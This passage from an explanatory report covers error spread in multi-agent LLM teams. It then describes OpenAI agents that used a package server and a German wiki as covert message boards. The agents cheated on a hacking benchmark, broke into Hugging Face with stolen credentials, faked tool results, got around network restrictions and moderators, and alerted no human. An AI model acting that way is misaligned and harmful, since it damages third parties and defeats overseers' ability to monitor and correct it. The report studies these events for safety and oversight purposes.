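Here hᵢ is the hallucination score of agent i's answer and L is the number of agents. The first formula gives the relative change from one agent to the next. The amplification factor A compares the last agent with the first, so a value below 1 means hallucination decreased overall.

A made-up chain of four agents shows how the measures work. For simplicity, the score in this example is the share of false claims.

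| Agent | What it does | Claims | False claims | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Writes a report | 10 | 4 | 0.40 | |
| 2 | Corrects one false claim | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | −25% |
| 3 | Draws two false conclusions from a remaining false claim | 12 | 5 | 0.42 | +39% |
| 4 | Deletes three false claims and one true one | 8 | 2 | 0.25 | −40% |

The amplification factor is 0.25 / 0.40 = 0.625, so errors decreased overall, though they increased when the third agent built on a mistake. Two false claims remain in the final report, and a reader might rely on one of them. The last agent lowered the score partly by writing less.

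Jamshidi and colleagues ran 250 chains of two agents and 250 of three, on ten topics from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. The average score fell by 16 percent in the two-agent chains, from 0.413 to 0.345, and by 36 percent in the three-agent chains, from 0.422 to 0.272. Factual accuracy also fell slightly in the three-agent chains, from 78.9 to 76.9 percent. Later agents seem to have removed or weakened some correct material along with the errors.

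Each model's average score exactly matches the average for its position, so GPT-5.3 apparently always went first in these chains and Llama-3-70B always went third. The improvement in scores may therefore be partly due to Llama hallucinating less by this measure.

A separate test with the three models in different orders helps separate the effect of reading earlier answers from differences between the models. The final score, where lower is better, ranged from 0.263 to 0.338 and was lowest when Llama came last. But GPT-5.3 also did better when it came last, scoring about 0.33 compared with 0.42 when it went first. Because this compares the same model in two positions, it is better evidence that reading earlier answers helped.

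*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports the opposite pattern for contamination, which compounded threefold across multi-agent pipelines. That contamination included preferences and instructions, which later agents can't correct from general knowledge. The chains in *Hallucination Cascade*, by contrast, covered well-documented subjects that the models had probably encountered in training.

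### Teams that talk in rounds

Agents on a blackboard usually read one another's work repeatedly, which gives an error more chances to spread than in a chain. Jamshidi tested six agents, including GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen3.8-Max, over five rounds on 1,317 factual questions. In each round, the agents answered after reading the previous answers of the agents connected to them.

This experiment measured hallucination as the share of claims that were unsupported and incorrect. The amplification factor was the share in the last round divided by the share in the first. Jamshidi also estimated a reproduction number for false claims by adding up the chances that agents would adopt claims from one another.

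When nobody interfered, the amplification factor was 1.00 in one table and 0.94 in another, so errors stayed level or faded. It rose to 1.28 when one compromised agent added false claims in the first round. It was 1.12 when two compromised agents supported each other's false claims, perhaps because they added fewer claims in total. The factor was highest, at 1.45, when the checker was biased towards accepting false claims.

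The sizes of these effects are uncertain because the paper's figures don't always agree. With the biased checker, for instance, the share of false claims rose from 8.9 percent in the first round to 16.4 percent in the fifth, which would be a factor of 1.84. But across the figures, errors consistently grew when someone interfered and not otherwise.

Growth also depended on who could read whom. With false claims in the system, the growth factor was 1.18 when the agents formed a ring, 1.37 when the team was fully connected, so that everyone read everyone else, and 1.45 when a few well-connected agents linked the others. The corresponding reproduction numbers were 0.86, 1.13 and 1.21. A small blackboard that every agent reads in full most resembles the fully connected team.

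More discussion led to more errors in these conditions. The share of false claims rose from 8.2 percent after one round to 16.1 percent after ten, while accuracy fell from 86.4 to 76.2 percent. The share of false claims also rose with team size, from 9.4 percent for three agents to 15.7 percent for twelve.

Working as a team could still be better than working alone. After five rounds, 11.8 percent of the six-agent team's claims were false, compared with 13.1 percent for a single agent. It isn't clear whether the single agent faced the same planted claims, so this small difference is weak evidence.

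### Can agents correct one another?

A shared board also lets agents find and correct each other's mistakes, and *Hallucination Cascade* shows that they often do. Jamshidi and colleagues matched claims in each answer with the closest claims in the next. The table gives the percentage of cases with each outcome.

| What happened to the claim | First to second agent | Second to third agent |
|---|---|---|
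| Corrected | 31.8 | 38.6 |
| Weakened | 18.5 | 20.4 |
| Still false | 24.7 | 17.9 |
| Became more false | 8.9 | 5.6 |
| Deleted | 10.6 | 12.1 |
| Was true, but distorted or wrongly removed | 3.4 | 4.1 |
| Changed in meaning | 2.1 | 1.3 |

Errors were corrected much more often than they got worse. But at the first step, about a quarter of the claims remained false after another agent had read them and could have fixed them.

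Agents may correct each other better when they have outside sources to check against. In the same study, a single agent that could consult outside documents reached 81.5 percent accuracy, compared with 76.9 percent at the end of the three-agent chains, where agents had only their own knowledge and one another's answers. However, the single agent also had a higher hallucination score, 0.352 compared with 0.272.

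Jamshidi's six-agent experiment is a harder test because some teams contained faulty agents. In one version, nobody checked the agents' claims. In the other, a checker compared the claims with outside evidence, and the software gave less weight to agents that made more false claims. It also temporarily excluded any agent whose share of false claims exceeded a set limit. The table gives the percentage of claims that were false.

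| Team | Without inspection | With inspection |
|---|---|---|
| No faulty agents | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| One faulty agent | 12.8 | 8.1 |
| Two faulty agents that supported each other | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| Biased checker | 14.5 | 9.4 |

Inspection removed roughly a third of the false claims in teams with faulty agents. Even with inspection, the four other agents couldn't cancel out the influence of two faulty ones. The checker wasn't an ordinary member of the team, so this is only indirect evidence about roles such as the critic in LbMAS. In other tests, the checker alone reduced false claims from 11.8 to 8.9 percent, and adding the other two measures reduced them to 7.2 percent.

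The benefit of inspection depended on the checker's accuracy. When Jamshidi randomly altered 30 percent of the checker's decisions, the share of false claims rose to 11.9 percent, slightly more than with no inspection. An unreliable checker can lead the software to trust the wrong agents and exclude good ones.

Combining different models didn't guarantee better correction. Without inspection, 14.8 percent of claims were false in a team of six GPT-5.3 agents, 10.4 percent in an all-Qwen team and 8.8 percent in an all-DeepSeek team. The mixed team's rate was 11.8 percent, slightly worse than the average of the other three. The mixed LbMAS team had a similar problem with mathematics.

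A checker that reads the whole board may also accept the mistake it is supposed to find. *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* reports that contamination fell by 20 to 79 percent when models verified their answers separately from the original context. In the website example, this would mean giving a new agent the server logs and asking what caused the failure, without showing it the three entries that blame the update.

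## What happened when AI agents set up message boards of their own?

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that the company meant to keep apart used a package server as a message board. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents on the server built on each other's discoveries and sometimes stopped each other's risky plans, but they based much of their work on a false belief about how OpenAI scored them. Between May and July, other OpenAI agents used a German wiki to share answers. In a September 2026 experiment, agents did harm in 0 to 5 percent of ordinary tasks and in 40 to 95 percent of tasks where they inherited another agent's unsafe work. The experiment covered a single handover, so it didn't show that unsafe behaviour can keep spreading by itself.

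### A request for help

OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that there were 198 tasks that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

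Each agent ran in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without open internet access, but could install software from Artifactory, a package server that all the agents shared. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, used messages and transcripts to reconstruct the agents' actions. The three work at METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks.

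Agents with impossible tasks searched the package server for ways to cheat and noticed traces of other agents there. Late on 8 July, one of them, which later called itself PHASEONE10841, decided it couldn't solve its task as intended and posted a request for ideas where other agents would see it. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files. Around 95 percent of the agents in the attack that followed ran on a research model that OpenAI never planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

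Agents had used the server this way before. In its technical report, OpenAI describes a training run on 12 May in which an agent needed a file it couldn't reach and left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI erased the messages when it rebuilt the server after an outage in early July, but the agents that started the new board ran on a model that had trained while the old board existed. Clearing a store doesn't remove a habit that a model may have learned in training.

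### Recruits and coordinators

New agents usually found the board while looking for a way to cheat. They read the earlier messages, chose a name, and asked for or offered help. Some teamed up with agents that had the same task.

About ten hours after the first message, an agent arrived with the same task as the founder and a much larger computing budget. The founder sent it a file of notes. The newcomer became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, roughly a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active. The agents that accepted them often passed parts of the work to others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had received work that originated with this coordinator.

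The board had therefore gained something like a weak control unit. In LbMAS, an agent acts only when the control unit picks it. On the package server, every agent kept running whether or not it had an assignment, and could ignore any it received.

The coordinator also appointed recruiters, who looked for agents with little budget left and persuaded them to try experiments that could ruin their own tasks. One agent agreed to an experiment and then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its promise, arguing that its own task was already lost and that the result would help hundreds of others. The reluctant agent seems to have gone ahead.

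Warnings spread through the board too. One volunteer agent tried to restart its own computing environment and then went silent. Over the next ten minutes, other agents concluded that it had shut itself down permanently and told everyone not to repeat the test.

Agents developed rules for shared work, including ways to ask others to wait or to veto a plan. These rules worked unevenly. One agent replaced a missing shared file only after announcing a countdown and receiving no objection. Another gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a riskier plan and went ahead when nobody answered.

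The names on messages were unreliable because any agent could post under any name. One agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an action it hadn't intended. On 13 July, some agents began adding cryptographic signatures so that readers could check who had written a message. At least 19 agents published the keys needed to check their signatures, and they sent 429 signed messages. One agent still appears to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

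### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents hoped Hugging Face held records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scoring worked. On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, it found a way to read data from one of the company's servers. A second agent repeated this and posted its version, and hundreds of agents left other projects to join in. By that afternoon, agents were running their own code on Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI says they did so on 41 of the production systems that process datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

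Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90 percent quickly joined in, although some may have taken part only briefly. The total of about 700 includes agents that did only preparatory work, such as looking for exposed credentials.

The 90 percent figure covers only the agents that reached the board, a minority of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. These agents were often stuck on impossible tasks and already looking for ways to cheat. They were also copies of two models, so similar reasoning could have led many of them to the same decision.

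Wijk and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify why 100 agents joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several reasons, and the researchers didn't check the classifications in detail.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| Find solutions or records of other runs | 89 |
| Obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
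| Explore an opportunity | 44 |
| Follow an assignment or a division of labour | 25 |
| Restart the software they had to attack | 25 |
| Help other agents | 21 |

Only a quarter of the agents cited an assignment or a division of labour as a reason for joining. Most seem to have joined because another agent's discovery looked useful for a goal they already had. A filter that searched the board for commands would have missed much of what attracted them.

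Agents generally recognised that the attack was outside their task. One noted this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems. When a peer posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the hesitant agent treated this as permission.

Some agents refused to join the attack. One identified the files that others had uploaded to Hugging Face as malicious and stayed away, and another called the attack "clearly unethical." OpenAI also reports that some agents took destructive steps to stop the transfer of private data. Others refused only in part. One agent had credentials that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and decided to do neither, but it kept using stolen credentials to investigate.

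The board sometimes helped agents restrain each other. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and asked the others for consent. Another vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get information or access), and the first agent dropped the idea. The agent that vetoed it had the same name as the one that had found the Hugging Face credentials. If they were the same agent, it objected to deceiving a person while helping others break into a company.

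No agent is known to have alerted a human. Wijk and colleagues found between three and six agents that considered it. Some decided that reporting wasn't their task or saw no way to do it, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead.

### A false belief about the scorer

Within hours of the first message, agents had worked out how to generate the correct flag for any task. They could have submitted it for full marks, but many held back because they expected that a model would also read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that hadn't used the specified flaw.

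OpenAI's scorer did not check how an agent obtained the flag. The belief that it did came from the ExploitGym paper and its published code, which some agents read after gaining access to the internet. The published version does make this check, and the agents wrongly assumed that OpenAI used the same version.

The agents acted on this assumption for days. They called an agent "poisoned" if it had seen its flag through an unintended route, because they thought the scorer would find that moment in the transcript. Some warned newcomers not to look at their flags. Recruiters told poisoned agents they had nothing to lose by giving up their own tasks. Between the evening of 9 July and the start of the attack, most of the activity on the board was aimed at satisfying or fooling the imagined check.

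The same belief led agents to alter records of their actions. Wijk and colleagues found altered tool results in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they examined, all in small tests. In those cases, the agents were trying to deceive the automated scorer, not people. OpenAI says none of the tampering attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

In some cases, the belief clearly spread through the board. The founder told the coordinator in messages that the scorer was strict about how an agent got its flag, and the coordinator built its projects around this. OpenAI also quotes a post that cited the paper and warned that having the flag wasn't enough.

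But agents could also reach the same conclusion by reading the paper, without seeing any posts about it. Wijk and colleagues don't report how many agents acquired the belief in each way. With the transcripts, a researcher could compare agents that had read only the posts with agents that had read only the paper. Without such a comparison, the number of agents that shared the belief can't show how easily it spread from one agent to another.

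In a smaller case, on the evening of 9 July, an agent created a mailbox where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent created one too, apparently without knowing about the first. Someone who looked only at the finished board could have mistaken the second mailbox for a copy of the first. The first clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found came some eight hours after the second mailbox appeared, when an agent inspected a mailbox and decided to adopt the "new convention".

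Agents did correct some false claims. When several of their environments restarted unexpectedly, one agent blamed memory errors, but this explanation lost support as others reported restarts that didn't fit it. Another agent predicted when the next wave of restarts would come and persuaded some agents to speed up their plans, but no restarts came at that time.

The belief about the scorer was harder to test. An agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it couldn't tell the others whether the flag alone had been enough. Some agents arranged for information to reach the board after they had finished. One attempt revealed the beginning of the command that started the scorer, but not how the scorer judged the flag. Checking the paper again would only have seemed to confirm the mistaken belief.

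An overseer who knew how the scorer worked could have recognised the error immediately. But an overseer who corrected it on the board would have revealed to the agents that their simplest way of cheating worked. OpenAI says that none of this effort improved the agents' scores.

### OpenAI's explanation

OpenAI says the July events happened because the agents tried to get high scores by cheating, kept working on tasks that appeared impossible, communicated without permission and adopted one another's goals.

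The company trains its models to work together through an official collaboration tool, and believes this taught them to look for collaborators elsewhere. During training, some agents left notes in shared systems as memory aids or to test how a system worked. Other agents found the notes, inferred that they weren't alone and began to exchange information. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In one training run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but serious forms, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

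OpenAI calls the incident an outlier and stresses that these tests lacked the safeguards in its products. In a test it created afterwards, the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with ChatGPT's instructions and software. This is stronger evidence about customers' agents than about agents in internal research, where the incident happened. An internal team had seen an agent using a message board in late May, but the people who led the response to the July outage didn't realise what the board meant.

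### Answers on a German wiki

In September 2026, researchers working with the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety nonprofit, published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* on collusion.wiki. It describes about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's and had ordinary web-search tasks. They posted on DseWiki, a German programming wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) reports that they used 3,700 names, which isn't necessarily the number of agents, since one agent could have used several names.

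The agents usually had to answer five questions in a row. They had plenty of time for the first but very little for the others, so an answer that another agent had already found was valuable. They were allowed to read the internet but not write to it, but they got around that restriction.

The agents began by posting lists of links on 24 May. Activity jumped on 16 June, and according to Willison there were about 13,000 edits over the following week. Agents exchanged answers, pooled results and impersonated the site's moderators. On 20 June, one agent posted a way around OpenAI's network restrictions, and 14 minutes later another reported that it had worked. This is a much clearer case of transmission than the belief about the scorer, although the second agent's report is the only evidence that the method worked.

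The agents also responded to attempts to remove their posts. A moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order. When an agent noticed this on 19 June, it made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ", so that the moderator would reach it later. Addresses linked to OpenAI first visited the wiki on 21 June. Activity stopped the next day, apart from a short burst at the start of July.

Those letters became part of a debate about whether the two boards were connected, because messages on the package server began with "zz". Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, traces the prefix to the wiki. Wijk and colleagues say instead that the prefix put messages at the top of the server's listing, and that the founder may have taken it from an existing item whose name began the same way. The researchers who found the wiki posts think the two groups of agents were separate. The groups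 could still have had a common source in training. OpenAI staff told Wijk and colleagues that the models in the July incident had tended to improvise message boards since at least May.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that the wiki activity wasn't related to the Hugging Face incident. A day later, the company acknowledged that its agents had used wiki sites as message boards, according to Reuters' *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged it hadn't publicly disclosed the episode and promised a framework for reporting misaligned behaviour. Fortune (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member, asked whether OpenAI had deliberately stonewalled Congress and whether the case proved the need for mandatory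 requirements. A few days later, Nolan's *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026) reported cases on other sites.

### Inheriting another agent's unsafe work

A dangerous idea can be rare among agents that work alone and still become common in a group, if agents adopt it more readily than they would think of it themselves. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, from a laboratory at the Chinese technology company Tencent, proposes this as an explanation for incidents like OpenAI's. If each agent has a small chance p of starting something unsafe, the chance that at least one of M independent agents does so is

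P = 1 − (1 − p)^M

If each of 20,000 agents independently has a one in 10,000 chance of starting unsafe work, the chance that at least one does is about 86 percent. The consequences then depend on whether other agents encounter that work and continue it.

The researchers tested whether agents would continue it with RogueHandoff-20, a benchmark of 20 scenarios such as handling refunds, releasing software and responding to a security incident. The agent has four tools. Two inspect the situation, one takes a forbidden action, and one resolves the problem safely. Inspecting the situation reveals why the action is forbidden.

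Each model faced every scenario in three forms. The first was a legitimate task, and the second was a direct request for the harmful action. In the third, the model was given a history in which an agent had received that request, inspected the situation and prepared the harmful action but had not yet carried it out. The model's only new instruction was "Continue". The researchers wrote these histories with a modified Qwen model that was less likely to refuse. They counted harm only if the model being tested carried out the forbidden action itself. The table gives the percentage of scenarios in which it did.

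| Model | Ordinary task | Direct request | Inherited work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0 | 90 | 95 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5 | 40 | 85 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0 | 10 | 40 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | 20 | 55 |

The gap between the first and last columns is large partly because the ordinary tasks included no harmful request. The second and last columns are a better comparison because they share the same harmful goal. Three of the four models did harm 30 to 45 percentage points more often when they inherited the work than when they received the request directly. For Qwen, which seldom refused anyway, the difference was one scenario. A model's refusal of a harmful request is therefore weak evidence that it will stop when another agent appears to have begun the job.

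Whether the history ended with a complete action seemed to matter more than how long it was. When GLM-5.3-Flash received only part of the history, it did harm in 6 of 60 runs, and in all six the history ended with a complete tool call. It did no harm in the 38 runs where the history stopped partway through reasoning or other text. DeepSeek did no harm in any of its 60 partial-history runs, but it also resolved none of them safely.

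Working code may help explain which ideas spread on the package server. At least three agents seem to have found ways to alter their records before another agent announced the technique that many others adopted. Wijk and colleagues suggest that this later technique may have spread because its author posted ready-to-use code and instructions. Similarly, the rush to attack Hugging Face began after an agent posted a working reproduction of the first break-in.

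The Tencent results are only a rough guide to such cases. Each model ran each form of a scenario once, so the outcome of a single scenario changes a rate by five percentage points, and a result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of almost 14 percent. The histories all came from one modified model and appeared as the tested agent's own earlier work, whereas an agent reading a message board sees posts by others, which it may trust less.

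Most importantly, the experiment ended after one handover. The agents didn't have to find each other, pass the unsafe work on or recover from it later, so the researchers didn't show a self-sustaining outbreak. If 55 percent of agents adopted the unsafe work they received, as GLM-5.3 agents did in this experiment, each affected agent would have to pass it to about two others to push the reproduction number above 1. The benchmark doesn't measure how many others an affected agent would reach.

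### Unintended channels between test runs

In the same study, the audit that found the shared workspace in SWE-bench Pro covered 14 agent-testing setups from 15 public code repositories. The researchers tested some of the possible connections between runs.

One connection came from the default settings of mini-SWE-agent, a tool for running coding agents. These settings put separate environments on the same network, so one environment could read from a service in another. All three test messages arrived intact, but the transfer failed when the researchers turned off the receiver's network. A similar attempt failed in Harbor, another tool, which gives each project its own network. Inspect, a third tool, includes templates that disable networking. Two teams running the same benchmark can therefore have different degrees of isolation without knowing it.

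Agents could also communicate through the applications used in tests. In one version of WebArena, a benchmark for web-browsing agents, separate runs use the same websites and accounts, so an agent could read text left on a site by another run, even one that has already ended. The researchers identified this possibility from the code and settings but didn't test it.

In the mini-SWE-agent test, the researchers gave the receiving environment the location of the messages. The audit therefore shows that agents could communicate through such a connection, but not whether they would discover it unaided. OpenAI's agents did discover one, on a server the company had provided for installing software.

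## How much did the records of those boards help investigators?

The records let investigators reconstruct most of the July attack, but they didn't prevent it. For the package server, investigators had the messages and the agents' transcripts, and could link 99 of 100 sampled messages to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI staff had recognised an earlier board on the server on 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, and had let the agents continue. For the German wiki, outside researchers recovered about 18,000 posts from public edit histories. Without transcripts, they couldn't establish how the agents had found the site or why they acted as they did.

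### What the package server preserved

On 20 July, OpenAI copied the part of the package server that had served as the main board. Wijk and colleagues report that the copy held about 20 million files and folders. Agents had written their messages as folder names beginning with "zz", so a simple search could separate them from everything else. About 1.2 million entries had the prefix. Most were fragments of files, because agents had to cut a file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it. Reassembled, the entries made up roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files. The investigators decoded about 4,500 of the files but inspected far fewer.

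The other 18.8 million entries didn't look like messages, but in a sample of them, more than 90 percent had to do with cheating on hacking tasks and less than 5 percent looked like ordinary use of the server. An overseer therefore wouldn't have needed to understand any messages to see that agents were misusing the server.

The investigators also had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' chains of thought. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens. The transcripts had no timestamps for individual actions, so the investigators estimated the times from moments when an agent had seen the current time, for instance by running a command that prints the date. To test the method, they hid known times and estimated them from the neighbouring ones. The median error was 12 seconds, and the largest was about nine hours.

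### What the transcripts added

Many messages made little sense by themselves. In its first post, the founder wrote only that its bug had "no consumer" and that it wanted an idea. Its transcript shows that "no consumer" meant the flaw it had to use affected only output that the program discarded, so the flaw couldn't lead to the flag.

The investigators also thought at first that "PHASEONE" referred to a phase of a large project. Only on their third visit to OpenAI did they learn that it was the agents' name for one of the agents, usually the main coordinator. Someone with only the board could have made the same mistake and never discovered it.

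In other cases, the two records supported each other. On the evening of 9 July, an agent told others to stop an experiment because the volunteers running it had gone silent. The transcripts show that seven agents stopped running in the five minutes before this warning, more than in any other five minutes of the surrounding 16 hours. The investigators didn't have time to confirm that the experiment was the cause.

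Evidence about motives came mainly from the transcripts, which include the agents' reasons for joining the attack and the few cases in which an agent considered alerting a human.

### Tracing messages to their writers and readers

AI analysts identified a message's writer by searching the transcripts for the action that had posted it. To identify its readers, a model listed the most important messages that each agent wrote or reacted to in each part of its transcript, and software matched the messages written with those reacted to. This produced a database of about 110,000 messages with their writers, readers and context. That is more than the board held, probably because the database included messages that agents had tried and failed to post. The database is therefore better evidence of who influenced whom than of how much the agents wrote.

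The investigators also had to check whether any agents were missing from their transcripts. They drew a random sample of 100 messages from 7 to 13 July and had an AI analyst try to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. The analyst traced 93 messages to the exact action and another six only to the agent. It couldn't trace the remaining message.

From this, Wijk and colleagues estimate that agents in their dataset produced well over 95 percent of the board's activity. If the true figure were only 95 percent, the chance of finding at most one untraceable message in a sample of 100 would be

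0.95¹⁰⁰ + 100 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹⁹ ≈ 0.037

or about 4 percent. The sample therefore supports a figure above 95 percent, provided that the AI analyst matched the messages correctly. The transcripts cover less of what those agents did, a little over 90 percent of their activity on the board, because many have gaps.

The same kind of test had earlier shown that the investigators were missing many relevant transcripts. OpenAI first supplied about 285, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators sampled 15 messages about the attack, they could trace only three to agents in that set. OpenAI repeated the test with more messages and estimated the set's coverage at roughly 30 percent. It then provided a larger set, chosen by searching for the board's address. The investigators learned that agents had faked tool results only after they had this larger set.

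This is good evidence for the transparency claim. The board gave investigators a separate list of what agents had written, which they could compare with the transcripts. Without that list, they would have found it much harder to tell how much was missing.

### Gaps and altered records

All 100 sampled messages came from the main board, so they can't show how much agents communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimates that this board held at least 95 percent of the unauthorised communication on the package server. Agents had started another board in a different part of the server about five hours earlier. They also exchanged files through an outside service and through datasets on Hugging Face, but the investigators' searches suggest that these channels carried only a small share of the traffic.

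Agents may also have changed the board before anyone copied it. Wijk and colleagues found attempts to edit or delete messages, but none that succeeded. They think it unlikely that agents altered the board substantially, but they couldn't rule it out because agents had gained administrator rights over the server by 19 July, a day before OpenAI made its copy.

Some transcripts contain false information, because agents had tested ways to fake tool results. These tests were easy to spot. In one, a command that should have printed "REAL" returned "SPOOFTEST". A skilful fake would have been harder to find. OpenAI says that no tampering reached the logs its graders and monitors see. That is hard to reconcile with these transcripts, unless the graders and monitors use a different record.

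Gaps also appeared when an agent's computing environment restarted, which erased the latest part of the agent's transcript and memory but left its messages on the board. The board therefore preserved evidence that was missing from the transcript. One agent came across messages of its own that it didn't remember sending.

### AI analysts and their errors

The investigators spent about $400,000 in model credits, or about $300 per transcript, during six days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI provided the credits free and raised the investigators' limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the analysis and wrote well over a thousand pages. Wijk and colleagues say they could not have done a similar investigation in that time without AI, but they couldn't check all of its work.

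They caught substantial mistakes. One AI analyst left a large amount of data out of an early chart, another invented differences between two sets of transcripts, and the first search for deception missed all the faked tool results.

GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack, and as an analyst it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change, labeled as temporary diagnostics, to a private Hugging Face repository. The analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI analyst suggested the first might have overstated the problem, since other agents on the board had approved the change.

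Wijk and colleagues didn't catch GPT-5.6 Sol lying, but they doubt that they would have noticed. This matters less for quoted messages, which a person can check against the record. The finding that agents rarely tried to deceive humans is weaker because it depends on an AI analyst having recognised deception wherever it occurred.

### The wiki's public history

Anyone could see the evidence on the wiki without OpenAI's permission. Moderators had deleted many of the agents' pages, but the researchers behind collusion.wiki rebuilt them from earlier versions kept by the site's software. Some short posts are lost because DseWiki saves only edits of more than 64 characters and another affected site saves only those of more than 100. The researchers removed personal information and published the rest for anyone to search or download. Mowshowitz reports that the researchers had found the boards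 partly by asking GPT-5.6 Sol where it would look for a board if it went rogue.

The archive preserves the wording and order of the posts, which was enough to show agents sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. The site also publicly logs its visitors' IP addresses, so the researchers could see when people at OpenAI had apparently looked at it. The first visits were on 21 June. On 26 June, 33 addresses linked to the company appeared, and that day accounts for 30 percent of all the visits the researchers attribute to OpenAI staff.

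The posts left basic questions open. The researchers couldn't tell whether the agents were in training or being tested, and say that the chains of thought would reveal much more about the agents' motives. They concluded that the agents had to look up facts on the web under time pressure, but Ars Technica described the setting as probably a test of hacking ability.

The archive also doesn't explain how so many agents found one obscure wiki. Willison suggests that the model may have learned about the site in training, so that later agents could go straight to it. Transcripts could help test this, because they would show whether an agent had searched for the wiki first.

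### When OpenAI noticed the boards

A record can prevent harm only if someone reads it in time and acts on it. The table shows what OpenAI knew about the activity on its package server and how it responded, according to OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The report describes no response |
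| 27 June | An alert led staff to agents using the server as a message board | On-call staff advised that the run didn't have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of the server | Took the server offline, kept its storage and revoked agents' credentials |
| 19 July | An alert pointed to unusual requests linked to the server | Investigated and stopped the hacking tests |
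| 20 July | Evidence connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack | Told Hugging Face and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages |

The record began on 12 May, when an agent posted the first message. By 27 June, staff had read enough to know that agents were communicating, so the failure that day was in deciding how to respond. OpenAI acted on 5 July but treated the problem as a break-in. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July, and agents had a new board the next day.

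The new board then ran for 11 days before an alert led OpenAI to investigate, and by then the attack on Hugging Face was over. The unusual requests triggered the alert, not the messages. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* describes how OpenAI learned of its role. On 20 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials it had found in its own investigation, and was told that Hugging Face had already done so.

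Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports OpenAI's admission that some early signals could have led to a faster response. OpenAI also says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That might have solved the problem in July, when nobody was reading the record in time, but not necessarily the one in June, when staff investigated an alert and let the run continue. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

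OpenAI hasn't given a comparable account of the wiki. If the researchers are right about the visits, someone at the company saw the posts and stopped the agents within about a day. That would be the quickest response to any of the boards, but agents on the package server kept exchanging messages. OpenAI's technical report doesn't mention the wiki, so it's unclear from the report whether the staff who dealt with the package server knew about it.

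### Disputes over scope and disclosure

OpenAI limited the outside investigation to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July. It says it chose those dates because a model first gained administrator access to the server on 26 June and the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face happened on 13 July. The investigation did not cover the earlier boards, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the quality of the company's response, so OpenAI is the only source for the explanation of why staff let the run continue on 27 June.

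It is also unclear how much of the older package-server board survives. OpenAI told Wijk and colleagues that moving to a new server had erased the messages, but wrote in its technical report that it had preserved the old server's storage. The investigators saw only one transcript from before the move.

Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports criticisms of these terms. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said they made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups such as METR depend on AI companies for access and have to consider whether they would lose that access by criticizing the companies strongly. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that concern about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders influenced how they drafted and edited their report, but they stand by its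 conclusions.

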